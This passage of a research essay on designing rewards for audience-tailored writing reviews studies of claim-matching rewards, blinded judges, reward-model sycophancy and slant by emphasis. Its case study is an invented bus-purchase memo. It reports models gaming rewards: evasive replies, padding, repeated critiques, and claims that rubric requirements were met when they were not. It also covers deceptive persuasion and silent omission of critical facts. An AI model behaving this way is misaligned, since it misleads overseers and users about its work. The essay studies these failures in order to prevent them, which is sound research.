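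Several teams have trained models on claim matching or something close to it, in each case comparing a text with evidence, a reference or a rubric rather than with a version for another audience. The most encouraging result comes from Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*. They extracted a list of claims from each doctor–patient conversation once, before training, and stored it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote clinical notes under GRPO. The reward was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares:

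- *precision*, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports
- *recall*, the share of the stored claims that the note contains

On new conversations, precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69. The same tool supplied the reward and the test scores, so the scores probably overstate the improvement. A separate GPT-5 judge rated the trained model's notes higher for completeness and brevity, but found little difference in accuracy.

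*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) most clearly shows what happens when a reward covers only one direction. The researchers trained a customer-support agent for T-Tech with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations. Precision was the share of a reply's claims that the agent's own evidence supported. Coverage was the share of the human operator's verified claims that the reply included.

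| Reward | Answers flagged as unsupported or against the rules | Responses that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 of the two | 32.5% | 68.3% |

When only precision was rewarded, the agent gave fewer text answers and became more evasive. It could avoid unsupported claims by replying briefly, leaving part of the question unanswered or passing the customer to a human. Stoianov and colleagues had already capped the precision score at 0.6 for replies with no factual claims, so that an empty answer could not earn full marks, but the agent still became evasive. When only coverage was rewarded, it included what an operator might have said, whether or not it had evidence.

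The terms of the drift formula would create similar incentives. A model can keep X at zero by asserting less, and O at zero by putting everything in both memos. Combining the terms helps, but under F1 a reply that covers none of the listed claims scores zero however accurate it is, and low coverage weakens the incentive to be accurate. Stoianov and colleagues therefore switched to precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage), which always gives some credit for accuracy. With the rest of the reward unchanged, flagged answers fell from 17.2% to 12.3%, and the agent met customers' needs about as often as before.

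Padding also turned up in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where the reward was the weighted share of a rubric that a reply satisfied:

coverage = Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j

Here s_j is 1 if the reply meets requirement j and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same kind of weighted sum as O. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on it wrote longer medical answers with more errors and more unnecessary content, and a judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. When Ryu and colleagues added a precision term, the preference rate rose to 68.0%, while coverage stayed about the same. A sentence counted towards precision only if it was correct and necessary. Sentences that addressed the same requirement shared the credit for it, so repetition earned nothing extra.

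That last rule guards against a problem reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a model was rewarded when its critiques of a text matched critiques by people. Rewarding recall led the model to produce far too many critiques. Rewarding F1 worked for a while, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and the matching score rose while its verdicts got worse. Jhaveri and colleagues trained for at most three passes over a small dataset, which may have been too little training for similar behavior to appear.

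A model can also write that it has done what the checker is looking for without doing it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against a rubric increasingly stated that its answers met the requirements, even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give those answers high scores. A keyword search flagged such statements in 3,082 of 4,096 replies. Similarly, a bus memo could include the sentence "this memo weighs the full costs of the purchase" but never mention the £3m. A checker should therefore have to quote the words that state each material fact, and a deterministic search can confirm that the figure is in the quotation.

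The list of facts also needs checking. About a quarter of the factual claims in T-Tech's operator replies lacked full support in the records that the agent could consult. When Stoianov and colleagues left those claims in the coverage target, 39.1% of answers under the F1 reward were flagged, compared with 32.5% without them. The council's six facts come with the question, so they are easy to list. For an open question, someone has to assemble and verify the list before training, and use the same list for both audiences. If the model being trained could write the list itself, it could leave the same awkward fact out of the list and both memos, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

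## What changes when the judge does not know the audience?

Each of these designs uses a judge or a reward model to read the memos. If it is told who a memo is for, it can favour memos that say what that reader hopes to hear, and training then rewards the drift that the penalty was meant to remove. *Blinding* means withholding the audience, or the user's stated opinion, from the judge.

### The same reply, scored for different people

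Demir and colleagues measured how far a reward model's scores depend on who is asking. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt in the race and gender pairs labelled invariant, using their model from before reinforcement learning. They scored each reply under its own prompt and again under the prompt for the other group. They kept only replies that their word-swapping rules would leave unchanged, so the text was identical both times and any difference in score came from the prompt.

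| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain under the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Comparisons in which that prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Gain for replies written for a white or male user | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Gain for replies written for a Black or female user | 0.153 | 0.088 |

Most of this is a constant preference of about 0.24 for the white or male prompt. GRPO cancels this preference because every reply to a prompt shares it. The rest is a bonus that replies receive under the prompt they were written for. Half the difference between 0.331 and 0.153 gives a bonus of about 0.09 for race, and the same calculation gives 0.15 for gender. GRPO doesn't cancel this bonus, so training rewards the model for fitting its replies to the group in the prompt.

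A small bonus can have a large effect in training, because a bias that barely changes the average score can still determine which reply scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) models stronger optimisation as choosing the best of a larger number of sampled replies, which moves the choice further into the tail of the reward distribution.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports larger effects. Three reward models scored the same replies to 127 questions under seven conditions that varied the user's profile. The profile explained 7% to 30% of the variance in scores. One reward model gave its highest scores when the user was distressed and vulnerable, while another gave that user its lowest. The paper concludes that a language model trained with the first reward model would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, and one trained with the second would learn to neglect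 them. Under GRPO, that follows only if the profile also changes the ranking of replies, which the test could not show because it used a single reply per question.

A user's opinion changes how reward models rank answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models questions with one correct answer and several wrong ones. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

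| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% and 100%. The reward model that Demir and colleagues used is the best of the five at resisting wrong suggestions, so a model can be swayed less than others by users' mistaken opinions and still be sensitive to their race and gender.

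Fein and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by finding and removing a single direction in a model's activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user. The same technique reduced biases about length, expressed uncertainty and the position of an answer. But it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other damage.

Deleting the suggestion from the reward model's input is cruder, but it would have worked on all of these questions, because the researchers kept only those that each model got right without a suggestion. The drawback would show up on the questions they left out, where a user's correct suggestion might have fixed the reward model's mistake.

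### Four ways to blind a judge

For the bus memo, blinding could take four forms:

- **Withholding the audience.** The judge sees the council's question, the six facts and one memo, and grades how well the memo answers the question.
- **Withholding the opinion.** The judge knows that the memo is for the taxpayers' association, but nobody tells it that the association hopes the answer is no.
- **Swapping the audience.** The judge scores each memo twice, once for its own reader and once as if it were for the other group, and the reward is the average.
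- **Reading the conclusion blind.** A reader who knows nothing about the audience records what each memo recommends, how confidently and on what conditions. The drift penalty D is the distance between the two records.

The table applies each form to the four pairs of memos. The first three columns are rewards, so higher is better, and their values are invented. The last column is a penalty, calculated from the probability each memo gives that the council should buy.

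| Pair | Audience withheld | Opinion withheld | Audience swapped | Conclusion read blind (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2. Opposite recommendations | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 3. Slant by emphasis | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 4. No commitment | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 |

A judge who doesn't know the audience can't reward a memo for pleasing it, so the memos with opposite recommendations now score about the same as the faithful ones. The case for the buses is close enough that a competent writer could argue either way, and a judge who reads one memo at a time has no reason to mark down a good argument. The slanted memos lose marks here only because we assume that the judge's criteria include balance.

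In this example, a judge that isn't told the audience's opinion gives the same scores as a fully informed judge gives for tailoring, because it can guess what a taxpayers' association thinks of spending £3m. Withholding an opinion is more useful when nothing else in the prompt implies it, as with a separate remark like "I really like this poem".

Averaging each memo's scores under its own audience's prompt and the other audience's puts the memos with opposite recommendations last, because a memo against the buses scores badly as advice to the clean-air group. We assume that each of those memos falls from 0.90 to 0.30 under the other prompt, for an average of 0.60. The faithful memos also fall, from 0.80 to 0.60, because the version about money doesn't suit readers who care about fumes. The noncommittal memos fall only from 0.75 to 0.65, because vague text suits everybody about equally, so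 they tie with the faithful memos at an average of 0.70.

This is the reward symmetrization that Demir and colleagues tried. As they point out, it changes training only when the swap lowers the reward of some replies more than others, and it never compares replies written for one group with those written for the other.

Reading the conclusion blind does make that comparison. It gives the opposite pair a penalty of 0.4, whereas the simple verdict penalty gives it 1, so λ has to be larger. At the earlier weight of 0.2, the opposite pair would still score higher than the faithful pair, 0.82 to 0.80. The faithful pair would score higher only if λ were above 0.25. The slanted and noncommittal memos still go unpenalized.

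### Comparing the pair without showing both memos

The safer way to compare the memos is to have the reader record each one's conclusion in a separate session, then have a simple program compare the records. Showing one judge both memos side by side partly undoes the blinding. If two memos cover the same buses, one about money and one about fumes, the judge can easily work out who the audiences are and what each would like to hear.

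Those records will contain errors. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four language models read the same conversations and judged which position the chatbot had taken. Qwen3.5-397B agreed with Grok 4.2 in 77.7% of cases and with the other two models in 86.7% and 90.0%. Agreement with Grok was probably lower because Grok called more conversations neutral when the others labelled them as leaning one way. These judges were not blinded, and a memo with an explicit recommendation should be easier to read than a long argument, but the disagreement shows that a stated conclusion is not always obvious.

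As with claim extraction, errors add up over a pair. A reader who misreports one verdict in ten, independently, will make a faithful pair seem to disagree 18% of the time. Taking the majority of several readings reduces random errors like these, but it does not help if the reader consistently calls cautious wording neutral. Such a reader would record "on balance, buy" as no recommendation every time.

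Blinding should hide only the audience's wishes and keep any facts that affect the answer. A reader who did not know that the neighbouring council has long rural routes would mistake correct advice against electric buses for drift in the conclusion.

### The memo can reveal its reader

A memo can still reveal its intended reader when the judge's instructions don't name them. One that opens with "your members' money" is plainly not for the clean-air group, and even without that phrase, a first paragraph about costs would suggest the same.

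Subtler clues to the audience may survive too. The replies in Demir and colleagues' test contained none of the race or gender words on their list, and came from a model fine-tuned on conversations that never mention a person. The reward model still gave those replies a bonus when paired with the prompts that produced them. Some may have contained names, which the swapping rules ignore, but designers can't assume that a text is anonymous just because it mentions no group.

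One way to test the blinding is to ask the judge to guess the audience. If there are two possible audiences and the judge is right about half the time, the blinding works. If it is nearly always right, the guess may or may not affect its verdict, depending on the task. Knowing the audience has less room to influence a reader who only records "recommends buying, 70%" than a judge who rates how convincing a memo is. Testing once before training isn't enough, because a model could learn to include more clues about the audience if they led to more favorable verdicts.

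Some researchers deliberately tell the judge about the user. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether a chatbot's memory of a user's biased beliefs affects its answer to a neutral question. The judge picks out the biased memories, identifies the incorrect belief, checks that the question did not call for it, and then looks for agreement in the answer. The criteria allow the chatbot to adapt style, format and tone, but not facts or morals. A judge given the belief may catch a concession that a blinded reader would miss, but it is also exposed to the kind of opinion that swayed the reward models in Fein and colleagues' test. An informed judge is therefore better suited to auditing a trained model than to being the only measure of drift during training.

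### Judging the fit takes a second judge

A blinded judge cannot say whether a memo suits its readers. It has no way of knowing whether opening with money was a good choice, so it can supply D but not the tailoring score T. The reward needs a second judge who knows the audience:

R = T from the informed judge − λ × D from the blinded reader

This reintroduces the bias through T. When the blinded reader's two records match, the ranking depends only on T, so the informed judge's preference for a favourable slant still puts pair 3 ahead of pair 1.

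Informed judges also make mistakes about tailoring itself. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) showed how easily a model can fake tailoring. They gave Qwen3.5-27B 100 prompts with no special instruction, an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, or an instruction to be warm. It never received any information about a user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated the replies for overall quality and personalisation, first without a user profile and then with two kinds of profile that Qwen had never seen.

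| Instruction to the writer | Overall quality | Personalisation, no profile | Personalisation, list of traits | Personalisation, full persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Write as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

The pretence made the replies worse overall but raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89. Giving the judge a profile reduced this inflation but did not eliminate it. The paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 10, so the persona scores below 1 are unexplained. When the judge had a list of traits to check against, plain warmth scored slightly higher than the pretence. A judge scoring how well a memo is tailored might similarly reward a generic bus memo for beginning "As people who care about every pound of public money, you will understand".

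Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared such judges with people. Five language models each wrote a generic reply and a personalised one, using facts about real users that human annotators had agreed were relevant. Three annotators then rated which reply they preferred given each fact, on a scale where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones and gave an average score of 3.18. When the same five models acted as judges, their average scores ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

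Part of the disagreement was about replies that explicitly mention the user's traits, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". People's scores for replies with and without such mentions differed by only 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges scored replies with them higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.39 points lower. Models that wrote such phrases more often also tended to reward them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This correlation comes from only five models, but it is a reason not to train a model on its own tailoring scores, since doing so may reinforce its existing habits.

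A reward model trained on the human ratings correlated with them at only about 0.3, similar to the better language-model judges. But the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325, and the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers. There may be no single correct tailoring score for a reward model to learn, and the two groups in the bus example would be better judges of the memos written for them.

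Judges also treat too many facts about the reader as relevant. When Zhang and colleagues asked which facts about a user should affect the answer to a question, people chose about 20% of them and language models chose 40% to 60%. One small model selected the user's creativity as relevant to an explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After GRPO training on the human labels, its output was that a factual answer should stay the same, and the share of its choices that people agreed with rose from 26.7% to 61.1%. For a tailoring reward, this suggests deciding which facts about the audience matter before the judge sees the memo.

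### Asking the informed judge narrower questions

Spohn and colleagues' remedy is to stop asking how personalised a reply is. Their judge rates one property at a time, such as how casual or how elaborate the reply is. The researchers then assign each simulated user's preferences at random, and the reward is

r = Σ p_j J_j(y)

where J_j(y) is the judge's rating of reply y on property j, and p_j is positive if the user likes that property and negative if not. Each p_j is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the reply says. If the writer knows nothing about the user, the expected reward is therefore zero, however biased the judge. A judge who overrates elaborate writing, for instance, adds as much for users who like it as it subtracts for users who don't. In a version of the measure with a neutral score of 5.5, the replies that pretended to know the user scored 5.42.

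This is a good way to test whether a model has learned anything about its users, but it relies on arbitrary preferences. It cannot directly score a bus memo written for a taxpayers' association, whose interest in money is not arbitrary. Narrow questions should still help, since "Does the memo explain the cost before the technology?" leaves less room for flattery than "Does this memo suit a taxpayers' association?"

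The choice of questions matters, though. Spohn and colleagues count "acknowledges uncertainty" and "prescriptive" as style. In the bus memo, those properties belong to the conclusion, so a judge who scored them by the reader's taste would reward the model for dropping the 70% when the reader dislikes doubt. Even a preference about style can affect accuracy. On Qwen3.5-27B, the method that matched users' preferences best also reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 10.5 percentage points.

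If T is a weighted sum of separate criteria, the designer can also constrain the signs of the weights so that an undesirable criterion never adds to the reward. Gaebler and colleagues suggest this constraint, having found that their fitted reward for Gemma gave sycophancy a positive weight. Sycophancy then cannot raise the reward directly, but it could still do so through correlated criteria, such as warmth.

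### A check in which blinding changed little

One experiment seems to suggest that this caution is unnecessary. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether chatbots use stored information about a person, for example by considering a pollen allergy when they plan a picnic. GPT-5 compared a reply from a system with memory against one from a system without it, and judged whether the first took the preference into account. Labels normally showed which reply was which. For 200 comparisons, the researchers removed the labels and shuffled the order. The verdict stayed the same in 95% of cases, and of the ten that changed, five went in each direction.

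This is reassuring about the benchmark, but it tests a different kind of blinding. Feng and colleagues hid which system had written each reply, but the judge still saw the preference of the user it was for. The judge may also have been able to tell the systems apart without labels, because a picnic plan that avoids pollen shows that its writer knew about the allergy. With only ten changed verdicts, the check could have missed an overall bias of up to about three percentage points.

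More importantly, nobody had trained the chatbots to satisfy this judge. On a fixed set of replies, a judge's bias matters only if those replies happen to trigger it, but a model in training can learn wording that triggers it far more often. A better test would compare blinded and informed verdicts on fresh replies throughout training. If the verdicts agree at first but later diverge, the model has probably learned something that appeals to the informed judge for the wrong reasons.

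Even if the two agreed, the judge might still be testing for the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues' judge passes a reply if its "suggestions, tone, or direction" seem shaped by the user's preference. With or without the labels, it would pass a memo that advised the taxpayers' association against buying the buses because that was the advice the association hoped to hear.

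## Can a model slant a text by emphasis alone?

Nearly every penalty so far has missed the slanted bus memos in pair 3, which share a verdict and six facts but emphasize opposite sides. The memos are invented, but Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, found a milder form of this slant in every model they tested, without having trained the models to produce it.

### The same facts with a different goal

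JANUS contains 160 invented decisions, 20 in each of eight fields such as finance, health care and law. Each decision has a recipient, such as a family comparing insurance plans, and six facts. Three facts favour what an institution wants the recipient to do, and three count against it. The model sees the facts shuffled and unlabelled, and writes a short summary to help the recipient decide.

The model writes two summaries for the same recipient, from the same facts in the same order, but with different instructions. The neutral instructions tell it to use only the facts provided. The goal-directed instructions give it a role and an aim, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join the plan, but never tell it to mislead anyone.

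In the insurance example, the neutral summary gives the family's maximum yearly cost as $8,900 and warns that its costs are hard to predict. The goal-directed summary also covers all six facts, but it writes "just $8,900" and presents the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". It also adds that this restriction keeps premiums low, a claim that none of the facts supports.

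The experiment varied an institution's goal rather than the audience, so it cannot show that models slant a text towards whoever is reading. It is still relevant because a tailoring reward would also give the model a goal, which for the bus memo would differ between the two groups of readers. An untrained model might slant less for an audience than for an employer who states a goal outright, though a model trained on T might slant more.

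### How to measure slant

A small language model, Qwen3-8B, first matches each sentence of a summary to the facts it states. In a manual check of 600 such decisions, it was right 97.8% of the time. Giannouris and colleagues then calculate five measures.

*Selection* compares how many facts on each side the summary includes:

selection = (favourable facts included ÷ 3) − (adverse facts included ÷ 3)

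*Emphasis* compares the length of text about the favourable facts, L₊, with the length about the adverse ones, L₋. If a sentence states several facts, we divide its length equally among them.

emphasis = (L₊ − L₋) / (L₊ + L₋)

*Ordering* takes every pairing of a favourable fact with an adverse one, which makes nine pairings when all six facts are present:

ordering = average of s over the pairings

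Here s is 1 if the favourable fact comes first, 0 if the adverse fact does, and ½ if they first appear in the same sentence. Only pairings that appear in both versions count.

*Specificity* is the share of the original numbers that the summary loses. *Framing* is an average score across facts. The small model compares the wording of each fact with the original and gives 1 if the new wording favours the goal, −1 if it works against the goal, and 0 if it is neutral.

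The researchers subtracted the neutral summary's score from the goal-directed summary's score. A positive difference means that the goal shifted the text towards it or, for specificity, reduced the number of figures in the text. The researchers tested 12 model configurations, counting some models twice because they ran those models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Measure | Range of shifts | Average shift |
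|---|---|---|
| Selection | −0.004 to 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | −0.028 to 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Ordering | 0.035 to 0.171 | 0.106 |
| Specificity | −0.005 to 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Framing | 0.146 to 0.305 | 0.202 |

The framing shift was statistically significant for all 12 configurations, the ordering shift for 11 and the emphasis shift for seven. The average framing shift of 0.202 is roughly equivalent to changing the wording of one fact in five from neutral to favourable. The ordering shift is equivalent to reversing about one pairing in nine. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest emphasis shift, giving the favourable facts about seven percentage points more of the text.

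Selection hardly changed, but this measure can miss omissions, because leaving out one fact on each side keeps it at zero. The researchers therefore also counted the summaries that contained all six facts, which made up 96.77% of the neutral versions and 92.86% of the goal-directed ones. The goal led to some omissions, slightly more of adverse facts than of favourable ones, but most goal-directed summaries were both slanted and complete.

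The direction of the framing result is more certain than its size. The small model's verdicts matched manual labels in 79 of 100 cases, and when the researchers replaced it with Llama 3.1 70B, the shift for one model's summaries rose from 0.185 to 0.294. The ordering result is partly due to a difference in instructions, because only the neutral ones told the model to stick to the facts provided. Without that instruction, the ordering shift fell from 0.092 to 0.071 for one model and from 0.085 to 0.055 for another, but remained significant.

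The slant also depended heavily on the subject. It was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in law, so a test using only legal questions would have detected almost none. Larger models and reasoning models were not reliably more neutral.

People noticed the difference, at least at the extremes. Two annotators compared the neutral and goal-directed summaries for the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring cases, with the full list of facts in front of them:

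| Share of judgments that picked the goal-directed summary as | Highest-scoring cases | Lowest-scoring cases |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to make the recipient act | 80% | 50% |
| More favourable than the evidence warrants | 56% | 14% |

In the low-scoring cases, the goal-directed summary often seemed more persuasive but rarely seemed misleading, so a rule against slant doesn't have to forbid persuasion.

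### Applying the measures to the bus memos

To score pair 3, suppose the association's memo spends 60 words on each drawback and then covers all three benefits in one 20-word sentence. The clean-air memo does the reverse. Counting the benefits of buying as favourable, the association's memo has an emphasis of

(20 − 180) / (20 + 180) = −0.8

and the clean-air memo has +0.8. The ordering scores are 0 and 1, because each memo finishes one side before it starts the other.

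The faithful pair isn't perfectly even either. Suppose the association's memo opens with 40 words on each of the two money facts, followed by 25 words each on fumes, winter range, noise and depot closure, in that order. The clean-air memo opens with 40 words each on fumes and noise, followed by 25 words each on the two money facts (combined in one sentence), then winter range and depot closure.

| Pair | Emphasis (association, clean-air) | Ordering (association, clean-air) | D from claim matching |
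|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful reframing | 0, 0.17 | 0.61, 0.94 | 0 |
| 3. Slant by emphasis | −0.8, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Claim matching still gives pair 3 no penalty, because the two memos make the same claims. The penalty could rise above zero only by accident, for example if the extractor missed a benefit packed into the short sentence. Real slanted texts would receive only a slightly larger penalty. If both memos left out facts as often as the goal-directed summaries in JANUS, and each fact had its earlier weight of 0.1, the omission term would average less than 0.01. That estimate assumes the judge notices every missing fact, and judges often miss some.

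The emphasis and ordering measures separate the two pairs easily, but only because the slant in pair 3 is so blatant. The gap in emphasis between its memos is 1.6. The gap between the two faithful memos is 0.17, which is slightly larger than the largest shift in JANUS, 0.146. Ordinary tailoring can therefore change the balance of a text as much as the slant that the models in JANUS produced.

### When the awkward fact disappears

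The models in JANUS had a list of six facts to summarise, so leaving one out would have been an obvious mistake. An assistant answering an ordinary question has to decide which facts to mention. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how a stored description of the user affects that decision.

The test uses 100 everyday questions. In one, a user whose power is out asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The assistant's memory records that the user has an attached garage, but the question doesn't mention the danger of carbon monoxide. Each question comes with two or three critical items that a good answer must include. Cahyono compared answers with and without one extra line in memory saying the user prefers short, simple answers. Two judge models read every answer, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

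| Model | Answers missing a critical item | With the stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

In 78% to 96% of the answers that dropped a critical item under this preference, neither judge saw any sign that something was missing. These figures are less certain than the increases in the table because the judges often disagreed about whether an answer gave such a sign (a kappa of 0.25). Language models also wrote and checked the questions and their critical items. Cahyono reviewed them, but no subject experts did.

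Most of the loss came from shorter answers. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across all five models and several descriptions of the user, answers missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often with a description than without one. The difference was only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. Short answers can still be safe. One 23-word reply to the generator question included the instruction to keep the machine at least 20 feet from the house, the garage, and any windows or doors.

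Another line in memory was closer to an audience description. It described the user as anxious about detailed health or money information and not good with numbers, but did not ask for shorter answers. Compared with irrelevant lines of similar length, it raised the share of answers missing a critical item by 7 to 12 percentage points in three of the models. When memory described the user as anxious, 61% to 78% of DeepSeek's reasoning traces included a decision to leave out specific information because of the user, compared with 1% when memory contained only the facts. A tailoring score that rewards reassuring or accessible writing could reinforce such decisions.

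Cahyono also told the models never to omit information that could change a decision, and to say so if they left details out. The instruction mostly led them to disclose omissions rather than include the missing information. When memory described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked for a simple answer, silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but 58% of Gemini's answers still lacked a critical item, down from 68%. Having the models list the essential points before looking at the user's profile restored more of those points in four of the five models.

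The bus memo is closer to JANUS because the council supplies the facts. If the council had asked only whether to buy electric buses, the model might have left out the depot closure for readers it treated as busy. A measure of emphasis can therefore supplement the fixed list of material facts but not replace it.

### Adding emphasis to the penalty

The most direct remedy is to put the measures into D. For emphasis, the extra term could be half the gap between the two memos:

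E = ½ |emphasis(y_a) − emphasis(y_b)|

This gives pair 3 a penalty of 0.8 and the faithful pair about 0.08. The earlier tailoring scores were 0.85 for pair 3, 0.80 for the faithful pair and 0.70 for the same generic memo sent to both groups. With those scores, any λ between about 0.07 and 1.2 ranks the faithful pair first. Using the gap in ordering instead narrows the range to between 0.075 and 0.3, because faithful tailoring changes the order of the facts more than their length.

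That range disappears when the slant is subtle. If a slanted pair has the same gap in emphasis as the faithful pair but pleases its readers more, no weight will make the faithful pair score higher.

Emphasis is also part of legitimate framing. To bring both gaps to zero, the memos would have to divide their space in the same proportions and present their facts in the same order, so the clean-air group's memo could no longer put fumes first and give them the most space. A strict penalty would remove much of what T rewards. The designer could instead ignore gaps below some threshold, but a model would probably learn to slant each memo toward its reader's preference as far as the threshold allows.

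A model could also satisfy the measures without balancing the text. Suppose the association's memo has three 60-word sentences, each with 55 words on one drawback and 5 on one benefit. The emphasis measure divides a sentence's length equally among its facts, so it credits each side with 90 words and gives a score of zero. The ordering score is ½, which also indicates balance. Measuring by clause would prevent this, but the model could still slant the text through its wording, since "just £3m" and "a full £3m" take up almost the same space.

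Instructions can also reduce the slant. Giannouris and colleagues kept the institution's goal but told two small models not to omit any fact and not to soften or amplify its benefit or cost. The framing shift fell from 0.185 to 0.065 for one model and from 0.234 to 0.087 for the other. In the first model's summaries, the order of the facts now leaned slightly against the goal. So a model can pursue a goal with much less slant, but the researchers did not test whether the instruction would still work if the model were rewarded for slanting. They also did not measure whether the new summaries suited their readers.

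### Putting the unwelcome facts first

Another remedy is to require the material adverse facts near the beginning, where a hurried reader will find them. A program could check this against the fixed list at lower cost than a judge.

The rule has to define "adverse" according to the reader. The facts the reader would rather not hear are the drawbacks of buying in the clean-air memo, but the benefits in the association's memo. If the rule required every memo to state its risks early, the slanted version for the association would pass, because it opens with three paragraphs of risks and leaves the recommendation until last.

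A safer rule would require both memos to open with the recommendation, the confidence in it and the strongest fact on each side. The clean-air version might begin: "The council should probably buy the electric buses (70%). They would end exhaust fumes on the routes they serve, but they cost £3m more to buy." The association's version could pair the £3m with the £4m saving. Each opening would still suit its reader. But the rule covers only the opening, so a model could still follow those two sentences with a page about fumes.

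In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) use a rule about openings to test conversations for sycophancy. A judge checks whether someone who read only the first few sentences would come away with the conclusion the user wanted, while the limitation that the evidence supports appears later or in a parenthesis. In one example, an engineer asks a chatbot whether it would approve a new database for critical use. The chatbot begins by saying that it would, and near the end calls the missing measurements "one small thing". By its own analysis, those measurements should have made the approval conditional. The chatbot made this mistake even under instructions that the researchers had tuned to do well on their rules.

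As a training signal, the rule could miss slanted emphasis. The judge first checks for wording that supports the user's view more than the evidence allows, and it considers the opening only if the conversation has already failed that check. Pair 3 consists of true facts and the right recommendation, so it might pass before the judge examined its first lines. The judge's instructions also describe buried conclusions as rare and warn against guessing at them. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge as a reward at all, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of the rules.

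### Comparing what readers conclude

Length and order are indirect measures of a text's effect on the reader. A designer could try to measure that effect directly by asking readers what they believe after reading the opening and after reading the whole text.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, did something similar with news. One simulated reader saw only a headline and photograph, and another saw the full article. If the two formed substantially different ideas of the event, the preview counted as misleading, even if everything in it was true. Three human annotators mostly agreed with the results, with accuracy above 94%. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had kept only the cases on which two models gave the same label.

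Models did much worse when they simply had to say whether a preview misled. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 42% of the misleading previews, and a version about 30 times larger caught 76%. Training the smaller model on labels alone raised its figure to 75%, and training it to use the two readers' interpretations raised it to 88%, though with more false alarms. Selective presentation was also hard for the models in *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public statements. The best of five models had an F1 score of 0.463 on omission or selective presentation, compared with 0.647 on exaggeration. Asking readers what they believe after reading a memo looks more promising than asking a judge whether the memo is slanted.

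Readers' beliefs can also supply a reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, simulated conversations such as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. The house has a fixed list of features, and a model playing the buyer reports what it believes about each one before and after the conversation. *Belief misalignment* measures how much further from the truth the buyer ends up:

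misalignment = (‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖) / n

Here φ is the list of true features, b is the buyer's beliefs about them, the bars add up the differences, and n is the number of things the seller said. Over 60 conversations, this measure correlated with human ratings of deception at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to keep the misalignment low. Misalignment fell from 0.42 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for persuading the buyer also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40. With a different training method, adding the persuasion score to the reward raised persuasion only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41. Rewarding tailoring might involve the same trade-off, because slant is part of what makes a text persuasive.

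### Could readers' estimates set the limit?

These experiments suggest a possible line between framing and slant: emphasis may vary as long as readers' estimates of the conclusion and the main risks do not. As a penalty, it could be

D_reader = |p̂_a − p̂_b| + average over risks of |r̂_a − r̂_b|

where p̂ is a reader's own estimate of the probability that the council should buy, and r̂ is the reader's estimate of how likely a given risk is to cause serious trouble. For the buses, the risks might be the higher price, the winter range and the depot closure.

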